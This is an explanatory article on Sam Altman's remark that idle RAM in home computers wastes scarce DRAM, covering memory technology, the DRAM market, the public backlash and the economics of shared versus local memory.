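# Sam Altman's remarks on RAM in home computers, and the backlash

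## What computer memory is and why AI needs so much of it

In the 29 October 2026 episode of Cheeky Pint, an interview show hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" for people to keep so much memory in their own computers while memory is scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. The remark set off a public quarrel that lasted until mid-November. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and now runs a rival AI business, mocked him, as Moore reported in *The people deserve to have their RAM too!* (2026), and so did PC owners and much of the technology press. Within a week of the episode, Altman said he wanted the world to make enough memory for people to install as much as they liked, though he still held that data centers use it more efficiently,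 according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Becomes 'Ram Altman' On X* (2026).

Desktop PCs and AI data centers use memory from the same few factories. Whether Altman had a point depends largely on that shared supply and on how the hardware works.

### Memory and storage

A computer keeps data in two places. Storage, nowadays usually a solid-state drive, keeps files for years whether or not the machine is on. RAM (random-access memory) holds whatever the machine is working on at the moment: the operating system, the open browser tabs, the level of a game that the player happens to be in. When someone opens a program, the computer copies it from storage into RAM, because the processor can fetch a piece of data from RAM hundreds of times faster than from a drive. Closing the program frees the space, and switching off the power wipes all of it. A decent desktop in 2026 might have 32 gigabytes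 of RAM and a drive some thirty times that size. (A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and one byte is enough for one letter of English text.)

Nearly all RAM is made of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. A DRAM chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, as the presence or absence of a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second. "Dynamic" refers to this constant refreshing, which stops when the power goes off, so the contents are lost. The flash chips in a drive, known as NAND, trap their charge behind an insulating layer and don't need constant refreshing.

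Flash is a different product from DRAM, but the two businesses overlap. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would switch some of its Korean flash production to DRAM, according to *is the memory shortage intentional* by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. DRAM was a large expense even before AI. Contrary Research estimates that it makes up nearly half the hardware cost of an ordinary, non-AI server.

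### Three forms of DRAM and the factories behind them

Desktop PCs and ordinary servers both use memory modules that follow the current standard, DDR5. Server modules have an extra chip to keep their signals clean and don't work in home computers, but they use the same kind of DRAM chips as desktop modules.

Phones and most thin laptops use low-power DRAM, or LPDDR. It runs at a lower voltage to use less battery power, and manufacturers usually solder it in place, so the owner can't add more. Some of the newest AI servers also use it to save electricity.

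AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The memory maker stacks eight to sixteen thinned DRAM chips and wires them together vertically, through the silicon. The stack sits a few millimetres from the processor, close enough for thousands of connections, which make it fast. An AI processor has several stacks, and each stack of the latest generation, HBM4, can deliver around 2,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 90 from the pair of DDR5 modules in a typical desktop.

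All of these are made on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across that each hold hundreds of chips. A wafer spends months in the plant, and the maker has to decide beforehand which kind of DRAM to build on it. Since a plant can process only so many wafers a month, using more of them for HBM leaves fewer for the DDR5 in PCs, and HBM also takes up more wafer per gigabyte. Makers can't always switch production from one to the other, because HBM needs stacking and packaging lines that DDR5 doesn't, and a plant with older equipment can't make the newest chips.

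Still, memory makers shifted a good deal of production toward servers in 2026. Most of the DRAM capacity they added in the second quarter went to server memory, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce cited in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* reports that the American maker Micron has been shifting its output toward server DRAM, and that the Chinese maker CXMT now earns more from servers than from phones for the first time. Suppliers have also "significantly curtailed" consumer DRAM, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. TrendForce counts PC memory separately, and its "consumer" category is mostly televisions, routers and similar devices. The cut is therefore evidence that makers move wafers toward the customers who pay most, but it doesn't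 measure what PC owners lost.

AI data centers also compete directly for ordinary DRAM, in addition to drawing wafers into HBM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (February 2026) reported that the big cloud companies had gone from buying HBM, low-power DRAM and the largest server modules to buying server modules of many sizes. According to TrendForce, this was because the companies were now serving AI models to customers as well as training them, and were building general-purpose servers alongside the AI ones to do it.

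Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, points to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating other software. That software runs on ordinary processors, which need ordinary memory. According to Counterpoint's numbers, carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), cloud AI systems used to have four AI processors for every ordinary one, now have two, and are heading toward one. In the newest racks from the chip designer Nvidia, each ordinary processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times what the previous generation had. That is the same amount as 47 desktops with 32 gigabytes each, and it doesn't include the HBM.

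Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of the industry's revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Together they took 87% of the quarter's $192.6 billion in revenue. Counterpoint's figures for the three, reported in 凤凰网, are within half a percentage point of TrendForce's and put CXMT fourth with 9%. Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond have much of the rest. They make older types of chip and have been picking up customers that the big three left behind.

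These are shares of revenue, which depends on prices as well as output, so a company with 25% of the market doesn't necessarily make a quarter of the world's memory chips. SK hynix's share fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, even though its revenue rose by 38% in the last of those quarters. HBM makes up a larger part of its output than it does at either of its big rivals, and TrendForce's explanation in Evertiq is that this held back the rise in its average price while ordinary DRAM prices were rising every month.

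### What a language model keeps in memory

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers until its predictions are good. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read through the weights again for every token. A drive is much too slow for this, so the weights have to stay in memory for as long as the model is in service. Faster memory lets the model answer faster, which is why AI processors use HBM.

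How much room they take is simple to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters. The usual format uses two bytes for each, so the model needs 70 billion × 2 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes, which is more than four desktops with 32 gigabytes each could hold. Engineers can round the parameters to less precise values, a technique called quantization, so that each takes only half a byte. This somewhat reduces the model's quality, and the 35 gigabytes it then needs is still too much for a 32-gigabyte PC, even without counting the memory the operating system uses. A quantized model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 gigabytes and will run on almost any computer. The largest models have a trillion parameters or more.

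Many of those very large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which saves a lot of calculation but almost no memory. The next token may need a different fraction, so a fast service has to keep all the weights in memory.

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but a model also needs memory that grows as people use it. To choose its next token, a model has to take account of everything in the conversation so far. Recomputing all of that at each step would be very wasteful, so the system stores intermediate results for every token already processed, both the user's and the model's own, in a key-value cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token in the usual two-byte format. That is trivial for a short question, but a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 33 gigabytes, about as much as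 the whole model does when its weights are heavily rounded.

Many users can share one copy of the weights, which saves a data center a great deal of memory, but each conversation needs its own cache. The amount of memory an AI company needs therefore depends on how many people are using its models at once and how long their sessions run, as well as on how big the models are. Agents need especially large caches because an agent working on a task for hours accumulates far more text than a person typing questions. Training takes even more memory relative to the size of the model, because for each weight the system also has to store several other numbers used to calculate which way to adjust that weight and by how much.

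### Running a model at home

Most people use AI through cloud inference, in which their question goes to a data center, the model runs there in memory that the provider owns or rents, and the answer comes back over the network. Local inference means running the model on one's own computer. The question stays on the machine, the model works without an internet connection, and there is no charge per answer. But the owner must buy enough memory to hold the model, and nobody else uses that memory when the owner doesn't need it. On a gaming PC, the model often sits in the graphics card's own memory, which is another type of DRAM. On a machine without a suitable card, it sits in ordinary RAM and runs much more slowly.

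Local inference is possible only if the user has the model's weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama. People often call such models "open-source", somewhat loosely, since many developers don't release the training data. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its most capable models, so customers can't run them at home and can use them only through servers that run them on OpenAI's terms.

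It does arise for open-weight models, which Altman was discussing when he made his remark. The timestamps for the Cheeky Pint episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) show that the conversation turned to computing power after about 25 minutes. About four minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware, Altman was discussing the expectation that people will run open models on computers they already own or plan to build. He then explained why he thought that was a bad use of the world's DRAM.

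## What Altman said and the argument behind it

Altman and Collison talked for 53 minutes over a beer. They discussed software bugs, mathematics and swarms of AI agents before turning to computing power, which took up about a quarter of the episode, judging by Cheeky Pint's chapter list. The remark about home computers was a short part of that conversation.

Altman began by saying that many people want local inference and assume that "the problem is solved now", since open models will run on their own computers and "we're not going to need all the stuff" in the data center. White (2026) quotes this part at length in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a* and adds "DRAM" in brackets after "stuff", though Altman may also have meant the processors and the buildings.

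Altman then objected that "from a global allocation perspective" it is "quite terrible" for everybody to keep "a bunch of the world's limited supply of DRAM" at home in their own computers, where it would "be used 5% of the time". When supply is this tight, he said, "you want maximum utilization in the cloud", and he found it odd that many people have the opposite intuition. White's wording differs by a word or two from Ehsan's (2026) in *OpenAI’s CEO Thinks Your Laptop’s Memory Should Be in a Data Center*, but the sense is the same. Ehsan's main quotation starts at "It's quite terrible", so it omits the phrase about global allocation.

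Looking at memory from a global allocation perspective means asking how the world as a whole could get the most out of a limited stock, which is a different question from whether a particular person should own 32 gigabytes. Private cars are parked most of the time, and a transport planner can call that a waste of steel without thinking that any one driver was foolish to buy a car.

The 5% is a share of time, or 72 minutes a day. EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) pointed out that Altman did not explain how he measured the figure, so it isn't clear what he was counting. He had been talking about local inference, so he may have meant the time a home computer spends running an AI model, and 72 minutes a day of that would be a lot for most people. If he meant any use at all, the number looks low, because a PC keeps its operating system in RAM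 whenever it is on, and a machine that is on for eight hours a day has at least some of its memory in use for a third of the time. 林 (2026), in *Altman談DRAM短缺，主張以雲端提高記憶體利用率*, a Taiwanese report that draws on the show's official transcript, treats the figure as a number Altman used to illustrate his own judgment, which seems the safest interpretation.

### What the headlines added

Altman was giving an opinion, with no "product plan, contract, or timeline attached", as Ehsan put it. He didn't propose taking anyone's RAM. Nor did he say that PCs should have none, which would have been strange, since a computer can't start without RAM and people need a working computer or phone to use ChatGPT.

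Many readers would have come away with a different impression. Tom's Hardware included the local-inference context in the body of its report but not in the headline. It used the words "by extension" to go from the claim that running AI at home is a bad use of DRAM to the claim that having DRAM at home is too. Moon (2026) reported the remark for Engadget under the headline *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, which presented an inefficiency as a personal failing. White went further, writing that, to Altman, the 32 gigabytes in a home computer are "tantamount to public greed". The words "greed" and "hoarding" came from the journalists, while Altman had talked about where the chips are and how often people use them.

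De Boer's title, *Sam Altman Wants Your Laptop's RAM*, suggests that Altman wanted the RAM in machines people already own. The oddest change is in TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'*, where the headline has Altman objecting "that you're using RAM in your PC", when his complaint was that people mostly aren't using it. Schilling's headline for *Sam Altman*, on a German site, keeps this point by calling *unused* memory in a PC "pretty terrible", but also leaves out local inference.

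Ehsan writes in a summary for investors that Micron shares fell 5% "after" Altman made his argument. The order is correct, but large technology stocks fell broadly that day, according to the article itself, so the drop is poor evidence that investors took the remark seriously.

Still, someone who heard only those two sentences could fairly conclude that Altman was talking about home RAM in general. He said "everybody" and "their own computer", and he didn't limit the point to memory bought to run AI.

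### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The world's supply of DRAM is fixed for now.
2. The memory in home computers sits idle most of the time.
3. A data center can share its memory among many people and so keep it busy.
4. A scarce thing should go where people will use it most.

Therefore, while the shortage lasts, DRAM is better placed in data centers than in home computers.

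Altman said the first two more or less outright. He assumed the third when he asked for maximum utilization in the cloud, and "global allocation" roughly means the fourth.

The argument holds only while its first premise does, that memory is in short supply. If memory makers could produce as many chips as they wanted, a gamer's new module would take nothing from a data center, and idle RAM would matter only to the gamer. Altman himself tied his point to a "supply-constrained environment". Supply is constrained for now. Samsung said in its third-quarter results that it was working with limited capacity and concentrating on AI products, as 林 reports.

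The conclusion also applies only to new chips, because the modules already in people's PCs won't work in servers. Memory makers can choose where the next wafers go, and they are already shifting production toward servers, as Altman favors. In its latest fiscal quarter, Micron took in $34.3 billion from its two data-center divisions and $13.1 billion from the division that serves phones and PCs, on Ehsan's figures. Suppliers still delivered what they had promised to PC brands and module makers in each quarter of 2026, but the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as more production moves to servers, according to a TrendForce analysis of 30 September that 林 cites.

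The argument works rather well as a reply to the people Altman had in mind, who believe that AI at home would make data centers unnecessary and so, presumably, end the scramble for hardware. It doesn't need the fourth premise. If everyone bought enough memory to run a large model alone, and then ran it for an hour a day, the world would need far more DRAM than if they all shared memory in data centers, and the shortage would get worse.

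A big exception is people who want to run local inference on computers they already have. Someone with a 32-gigabyte gaming PC who loads a small model that takes up 4 gigabytes buys no new memory, uses memory that was idle, and slightly reduces the load on a data center. That is an improvement by Altman's standard. His objection applies to people who would buy extra memory to run models locally.

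The fourth premise is the most open to dispute because it equates memory's worth with how much of the time it is in use. Andrew Freedman, who wrote the report for Tom's Hardware, observed that Altman's case assumes memory running constantly in an AI data center is worth more than memory in a machine used for spreadsheets, browsing, games or the occasional local model (as related by 林). But more use doesn't always mean more value. A fire engine sits idle most of the time, and using it for deliveries wouldn't be an improvement. The argument must also assume that an hour of use is worth about the same in both places, or at least that an hour of home use isn't worth enough more to make up for the idle time. How much more it would have to be worth depends on how much memory sharing really saves.

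### Twenty PCs and one shared pool

Twenty people who each own a PC with 32 gigabytes of RAM have 640 gigabytes between them. If the 5% figure is right, each person uses their PC's memory for 72 minutes a day, which adds up to 24 hours across the group. Even if each of them needed all 32 gigabytes during that time, a single 32-gigabyte pool in a data center could serve all twenty, provided they took turns around the clock. If everyone shared memory this way, the world would need one-twentieth as much.

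But people don't take turns around the clock. Suppose that all twenty fit their 72 minutes into the same three hours of the evening. Each person still uses the memory 5% of the day, but the group's 24 hours of use now falls within three, so on average eight people need memory at once. If the load stays at eight throughout, the pool needs 8 × 32 = 256 gigabytes, and the saving falls from 20-fold to 2.5-fold.

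saving = memory in all the PCs ÷ memory in use at the busiest moment

Average use sets an upper limit on the saving, though it doesn't appear in the formula. The pool reaches that limit only if demand is perfectly even.

| Owners active at the busiest moment | Pool needed | Saving | Average share of the pool's capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 GB | 20-fold | 100% |
| 4 | 128 GB | 5-fold | 25% |
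| 8 | 256 GB | 2.5-fold | 12.5% |
| 20 | 640 GB | none | 5% |

The last column is a problem for the third premise. With eight people active at the peak, the pool is unused for 21 hours a day. That is better than twenty idle PCs, but far from maximum utilization.

Twenty people sharing a single 32-gigabyte pool would often want it at the same time, even if they didn't all tend to use it in the evening. If each person used it at random times, an owner who sat down to use it would find at least one of the other nineteen wanting it about 62% of the time. A pool with room for four people at once would be enough 99.7% of the time, with a fifth of the memory needed to give all twenty their own 32 gigabytes.

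Chance spikes in demand matter less as the number of users grows. If 20,000 people are each active 5% of the time, at random moments, about 1,000 are active on average, and the number hardly ever goes above 1,100. A shared pool with room for 1,100 needs about one-eighteenth of the memory that 20,000 separate computers would, close to the limit of one-twentieth. A data center has millions of customers, so chance spikes hardly matter to it. Shared habits are a bigger problem, because 20,000 people who all come home and log on at six need as much memory per person as twenty who do the same. A large AI company can fill some of the quiet hours with customers in other time zones and run less urgent work at night. How even its demand ends up has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the 5% figure.

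The example leaves out two things, which pull in opposite directions.

One is that the twenty owners still need computers. If each keeps 8 gigabytes for the operating system and a browser and hands over the other 24, 160 gigabytes always stay at home. With eight people active at the peak, the pool needs another 192, for a total of 352 gigabytes and a 1.8-fold saving. Even if only one person were active at a time, the saving couldn't exceed 3.5-fold.

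The other favors Altman and applies only to AI. Eight people playing different games each need their own memory, but eight people using the same language model in a data center can share one copy of its weights. If the weights take 20 gigabytes and each conversation takes 2, eight PCs need 8 × 22 = 176 gigabytes in total, while a data center needs 20 + (8 × 2) = 36. A busy evening therefore requires much less extra memory in the data center than it does in the table. So the argument is much stronger for local inference, which Altman was discussing, than for home RAM in general, which most of the headlines were about.

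The argument also depends more on the fourth premise when the saving is smaller. With a 20-fold saving, an hour of home use would have to be worth twenty times as much as an hour of cloud use for the memory to do as much good at home, and few people would value using a spreadsheet at home that highly. With a 2.5-fold saving, it would have to be worth only two and a half times as much, and someone who cares about privacy or wants a game to respond instantly might easily think it is.

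### Memory makers and the cost of a gigawatt

Altman also gave a reason for the tight supply, which supports his first premise. Memory makers used to "invest $20 billion of CapEx to make $19 billion", he said in the passages that Ehsan quotes. (CapEx is capital spending, here on factories and equipment.) They "almost went bankrupt by making too many fabs", or chip factories, so they became slow to build. The figures are round and he named no company or year, so they are probably best read as an illustration of a bad investment.

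Altman says times have changed and each of these companies will now make "like $100 billion of free cash flow in a year", meaning cash left over after running costs and investment. A forecast from Micron, the smallest of the big three, makes this more plausible. It expects revenue of about $61.5 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, and at that pace it would reach Altman's figure by keeping around 40% of revenue as free cash flow. But if Altman is right about the money, these companies can afford new factories, so caution is a weaker reason for supply to stay fixed for long.

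Altman made a similar appeal to scarcity when he talked about Jalapeno, an AI processor that OpenAI is designing with the help of AI. According to White, he said "we all have a shared interest" because the world will be "limited in its silicon capacity". White reports that Altman thought AI might find major gains in efficiency or even something as important as the transistor. If it did, the same chips would do more for everyone. White was unimpressed, and asked what the point of such hardware would be if ordinary people couldn't own it.

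The last of these claims was about cost. AI companies measure data centers by the electric power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman gave $70 billion as an example of the five-year cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity, and said that "if that number were 20 instead of 70, we should be much happier". That would cut the yearly cost of each gigawatt from $14 billion to $4 billion. Ehsan notes that Altman presented the lower figure as what a buyer would wish for, and that memory is only part of the total cost.

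## The backlash and the case against him

The mockery began on X on 29 October, the day the episode came out. Jez Corden's *You don't hate him enough*, in Windows Central, includes three posts from that day, which contain most of the case critics later made. One poster blamed Altman for causing the shortage and then scolding people for hoarding memory. Another asked whether to rent a lawn mower from OpenAI, since the one at home was running only once a week. A third understood Altman to mean that people want to own property and shouldn't be allowed to.

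Corden's article appeared on 30 October and was probably the harshest in the press. Its headline calls Altman a "sociopath", and much of the text has the same tone. Corden also argues that memory is scarce because AI companies buy so much of it, and that those companies have yet to deliver benefits, "either social or fiscal", that would justify this.

Engadget and TechRadar followed on 31 October. TechRadar described Altman's view as "rather unpopular" and reported that consumers online had taken it badly. By 2 November the jokes had reached Hungary, where the PC magazine PCWPlus ran a round-up of memes, *Téged is felbosszantott Sam Altman RAM-os kijelentése?* In it, József Ledneczki wondered how Altman would feel about a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory whose most-used program is Notepad, an example Altman could have used himself.

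It's hard to tell how many PC owners were angry. The evidence is a handful of posts that journalists picked out and the amount of coverage, which is a little misleading because Windows Central, Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and GamesRadar+ all belong to one British publisher, Future. Several writers also seem to have worked from other people's reports instead of the show. Corden credits the quotation to Tom's Hardware, and TechRadar credits it to the games site IGN. That may partly explain why local inference dropped out of the story so quickly.

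Elon Musk had joined in by 2 November. On X, which he owns, he posted a film-based meme in which a German officer of the Second World War seems to be hunting for people hiding sticks of DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim*. Musk wrote, "The people deserve to have their RAM too!" Moore covered the post for TechRadar the next day and commented, "For once, Musk is right".

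The meme portrays Altman as someone who would search houses and take the chips away, which he hadn't suggested. Musk was also an unlikely defender of PC owners, because his AI business runs its chatbot, Grok, in data centers that need the same HBM and server memory as OpenAI's. He and Altman have fought each other in court, so he had reasons unrelated to gamers to enjoy the backlash.

### The ram-altman script

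Altman answered his critics on X on 4 November, but TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* found his solution to the shortage "unconvincing". He also temporarily changed his display name there to "Ram Altman". According to Pell's *RAM Altman Script Emails Sam Altman* (2026), the developer Iain Kay borrowed the name for a program. A programmers' joke site posted it on 7 November under the title *Some Wrote A Bash Script That Writes To Sam Altman* (2026), and the technology press reported on it on 9 November.

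The program, ram-altman, is a bash script, a text file of commands for a Linux computer. Kay put it on GitHub, where anyone can download it. Every five minutes it logs how much of the computer's memory is available. Once a day it can turn the log into an email to Altman, provided that more than 10% of the memory is available, according to Gasaitytė (2026) in *Ram-Altman script emails Sam Altman about unused RAM*. Kay wrote eight subject lines (one is "You missed a spot"), ten messages and six sign-offs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spoof program monitors and emails your RAM usage to Sam Altman*. If the script mixes them freely, it can produce 480 different emails.

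Scripts of this sort usually get their numbers from /proc/meminfo, a file where Linux reports its current memory use. The file distinguishes "free" memory, which holds nothing, from "available" memory, which also includes most of the space that Linux has filled with copies of recently opened files. These copies make the files quicker to open again, and Linux can clear them at once if a program needs the room. Kay's description of the project uses the word "available". If the script follows Linux's definition, it reports memory as wasted even when the computer is benefiting from it.

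Kay left the recipient's address out of ram-altman, so despite the headlines, it doesn't email Altman by default. Users have to supply an address and presumably a mail account to send from. TechRadar's *Can it also report how much RAM is sitting in warehouses* points out that the script could reach Altman only if the user somehow had his private address. (The title comes from a quip about memory that OpenAI is supposedly stockpiling.) A dry-run mode displays the email without sending it. The script doesn't work on a Mac, but Windows users can run it through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, or try a PowerShell version.

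Kay also asked people not to overdo it. One email a day is a joke, but thousands could amount to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of messages makes a system unusable. Pell reports that by 18 November the hosts of the podcast Zero Downtime were discussing the script, and one wondered whether Altman had changed his email address yet.

When asked, in effect, whether any of this was serious, Kay answered, "The memory accounting is. The correspondence isn't." The accounting is strict, though, because the script stays quiet only if no more than 10% of the memory is available, or 3.2 gigabytes on a PC with 32. A computer that full is close to running out and having to move data to its much slower drive, so nearly every healthy PC fails the test. The script also measures a share of the memory's capacity at a given moment, while Altman's 5% was a share of time. A PC with half its memory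 in use around the clock would score 100% on time and 50% on capacity.

The joke depends on the broadest interpretation of Altman's remark, that any spare memory in a home computer is wasted, whatever the owner bought it for. According to the project's description, part of which appears in GamesRadar+'s *Dev creates a tool to automatically inform Sam Altman*, Altman "can't fix the problem if nobody tells him where the RAM is". GamesRadar+ and Pell both report that Altman himself complained that people had taken the remark out of context.

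### OpenAI's interest in the answer

Many of the critics' replies came down to "he would say that". It's a better objection than it sounds.

OpenAI sells access to models that run in data centers, and somebody who runs an open model at home pays it nothing. If next year's wafers go to servers, OpenAI will have more memory to buy, and the alternative to its product will become more expensive. Windows Central pointed out that Altman has said he hopes OpenAI will one day rent out computing power "on a meter", like water or electricity. A company with that plan has an obvious reason to dislike people running models on their own computers. On 5 November the blogger Brad Salomons (2026) wrote in *memory leaks* that utopian ideals are always a little suspect when they come from billionaires, and that Altman was entirely on the side of his company's interests.

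An older email gives some evidence of how Altman thinks about local models. In October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on consumer hardware, about as capable as the company's 2020 model, GPT-3. He wanted to do it before Stability, a startup known for a free image generator, or anyone else did. He thought this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison posted the passage on his blog in July 2026.

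So Altman was judging local models by their effect on OpenAI's rivals four years before he called them a poor use of memory. But the email also counts against critics' view that he wants nobody to run AI at home, because in it he proposed helping people do so. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. However, a company can give away its weaker models and still prefer to sell access to its best ones on its own servers.

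None of this refutes Altman's argument, because sharing memory would save the same amount whoever proposed it. If having an interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit most of the critics' arguments too. PC owners want cheaper modules, and Musk needs the same chips as OpenAI. Windows Central and Tom's Hardware both tell readers that they may earn a commission on purchases made through their links, and Tom's Hardware has a section for RAM deals.

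Altman's stake in the answer does matter for the parts of his argument that listeners have to take on trust. TrendForce and others publish figures on memory scarcity, so nobody needs his word for that. But he left the 5% figure unexplained, and at least one games journalist thinks it is badly wrong, judging by the title of GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5%*. Listeners also can't check how heavily data centers use their memory, though OpenAI knows the figure for its own servers. People with a stake in such numbers tend to round them in their own favor, often without noticing, and they see other people's waste more easily than their own.

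Someone who runs an AI company is also likely to value an hour of AI use more than an hour of a video game, and no measurement can correct for that. The charge of self-interest is therefore a reason to check the two utilization figures and to be wary of Altman's judgments about value, but it does not affect the arithmetic of sharing.

### What owners get from memory they aren't using

A lawn mower that runs for an hour a week is in use 0.6% of the time. By Altman's standard it is about eight times as wasteful as a home computer's RAM. A few neighbors share one, but everybody wants it on the same dry weekends and arranging turns is a nuisance. Most people are happy to let a mower sit in the shed so they can cut the grass when they feel like it.

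The comparison is flawed because there is no shortage of lawn mowers. If factories could make only a limited number each year and professional gardeners couldn't get them, a mower that spent 167 hours a week in a shed would look worse. The person who made the joke may have anticipated this objection, since they added in the same post that consumers hadn't caused the DRAM shortage. Even if that's right, it doesn't change the best use of the next chip, though it does make Altman an irritating person to hear the argument from.

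People often buy memory for the spare capacity. Someone who edits video might need 12 of their 32 gigabytes on an ordinary day and 30 on the afternoon a big project is due. The extra 18 gigabytes are empty for most of the month, but that afternoon would go very badly without them. The editor couldn't use memory over the internet instead, because a processor gets data from its own RAM in about a ten-millionth of a second, while a message to a data center and back takes about a hundredth of a second, or 100,000 times as long. The whole job would have to move to the cloud, along with the software and all the footage.

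People who run AI models at home have other reasons to want their own memory. Privacy matters to doctors and lawyers with confidential files, and working offline matters on a ship. A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it, which cloud customers can't count on. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the day it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying customers only after much protest.

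People who never run a model at home may benefit as well. If enough customers can fall back on their own machines, a cloud company that raises its prices or worsens its terms will lose some of them. This is true even if those machines sit idle 95% of the time, provided they have enough memory to run a decent model. A second supermarket keeps prices down in roughly the same way for people who never shop there. The size of the benefit depends on how well the cloud companies already compete, and at the moment they compete hard. Many firms also run open-weight models for customers in the firms' own data centers, so a customer who leaves OpenAI doesn't have to buy a computer.

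The person who thought Altman wanted to stop people from owning property was wrong about what he proposed. The fear makes more sense as one about prices. If enough wafers go to servers, a good computer becomes so expensive that many people rent computing power instead and depend on whoever provides it. The fear has some basis, since Altman has talked about selling computing power on a meter. But the same thing would happen even if he had said nothing, as long as cloud companies kept outbidding PC makers for chips.

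These are good reasons to think idle memory can be worth having, but they don't show that it is worth more to its owner than to somebody else. Privacy matters a lot to the doctor, but it may matter much less to someone who already keeps ten years of mail and photographs on Google's servers. And in a shortage, the owner of Ledneczki's 64-gigabyte Notepad machine has left a little less memory for a student trying to buy 16. Altman's complaint has some force there, and it would have just as much if data centers didn't exist.

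### Busy memory and useful memory

A user could stop ram-altman's emails by running a program that fills the computer's memory with random numbers and does nothing with them. More than 90% of the memory would then be in use, but nobody would benefit.

To compare a home with a data center, one has to put a value on the use. Memory does more good at home when:

value of an hour's use at home × share of time in use at home > value of an hour's use in the cloud × share of time in use in the cloud

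Suppose that home memory is in use 5% of the time, as Altman said, and data center memory is in use 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for this example. For the memory to do more good at home, an hour of use there has to be worth more than twelve times as much as an hour of use in the cloud. Reading the news in a browser probably isn't worth that much if the cloud hour would have gone to someone debugging hospital software. An afternoon of video editing might be if the cloud hour would have gone to making novelty pictures.

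Whether the next wafer should go to AI or home computers depends on what the extra memory would do in each place, but most of the public quarrel was about whether AI as a whole is worth more than home computing as a whole. The first 8 gigabytes in a PC are worth a great deal because the machine is hardly usable without them, while the last 16 gigabytes of 64 may be worth almost nothing. Data centers are presumably similar. An AI company already gives memory to its most valuable work, so an extra wafer would go to less valuable uses, such as longer conversations for free users or another batch of generated video. Someone could therefore think AI is the most important technology in history and still prefer that the next module go into a desktop, or find chatbots tiresome and still think a gamer's fourth module is a waste.

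Salomons runs local models himself with a free program called Ollama, so he is one of the people Altman was talking about. He goes further and objects that Altman assumes AI from large companies is a social good, which people haven't agreed on. They are still arguing about the resources it consumes, intellectual property and the destruction of jobs. Going straight to how much more memory AI should get skips that argument.

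This is more damaging than the point about utilization. If an hour of cloud AI does more harm than good, its value in the formula is negative, and keeping the memory busier makes the world worse. No figure for idle RAM could then support Altman's conclusion. Salomons's objection requires only that the question be unsettled, which it clearly is. He doesn't claim to know that the value is negative.

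Corden's version, that AI companies have produced nothing of value, is much harder to defend. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots by choice and many of them pay, which strongly suggests they get something from it. That benefit has to be weighed against the losses, but it doesn't settle Salomons's question, because those who lose out may be different people, such as an illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures.

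All of this has much less force for people who want to run AI on their own computers, because they have already decided that AI is worth using. They are choosing between a language model at home and the same model, or a better one, in a data center. The answers are worth about the same in either place, so the case for the home machine has to rest on privacy, control and working offline. It's much harder to make the same comparison with a game or a spreadsheet, because the data center would use the memory for something else.

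### Whether prices can settle it

An economist might reply that nobody needs to work out any of these values, because prices already reflect them. Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1945 essay, using tin as his example. If somebody finds a new use for tin, its price goes up and everyone else uses less. They don't need to know what the new use is or think about how tin should be allocated overall. Each of them only has to decide whether tin is still worth the money, which they can judge better than any planner.

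Suppose 32 gigabytes of DRAM cost $400, an illustrative price, and last five years. An owner who uses the memory 72 minutes a day gets 2,190 hours of use, at about 18 cents an hour. A data center that pays the same price and keeps the memory busy 60% of the time gets 26,280 hours, at about 1.5 cents an hour. The home buyer pays twelve times as much per hour, and if they buy it anyway, they presumably think an hour is worth at least 18 cents. That judgment includes the value they place on privacy, convenience and the comfort of having memory in reserve. The 18 cents also covers the time the memory sits idle.

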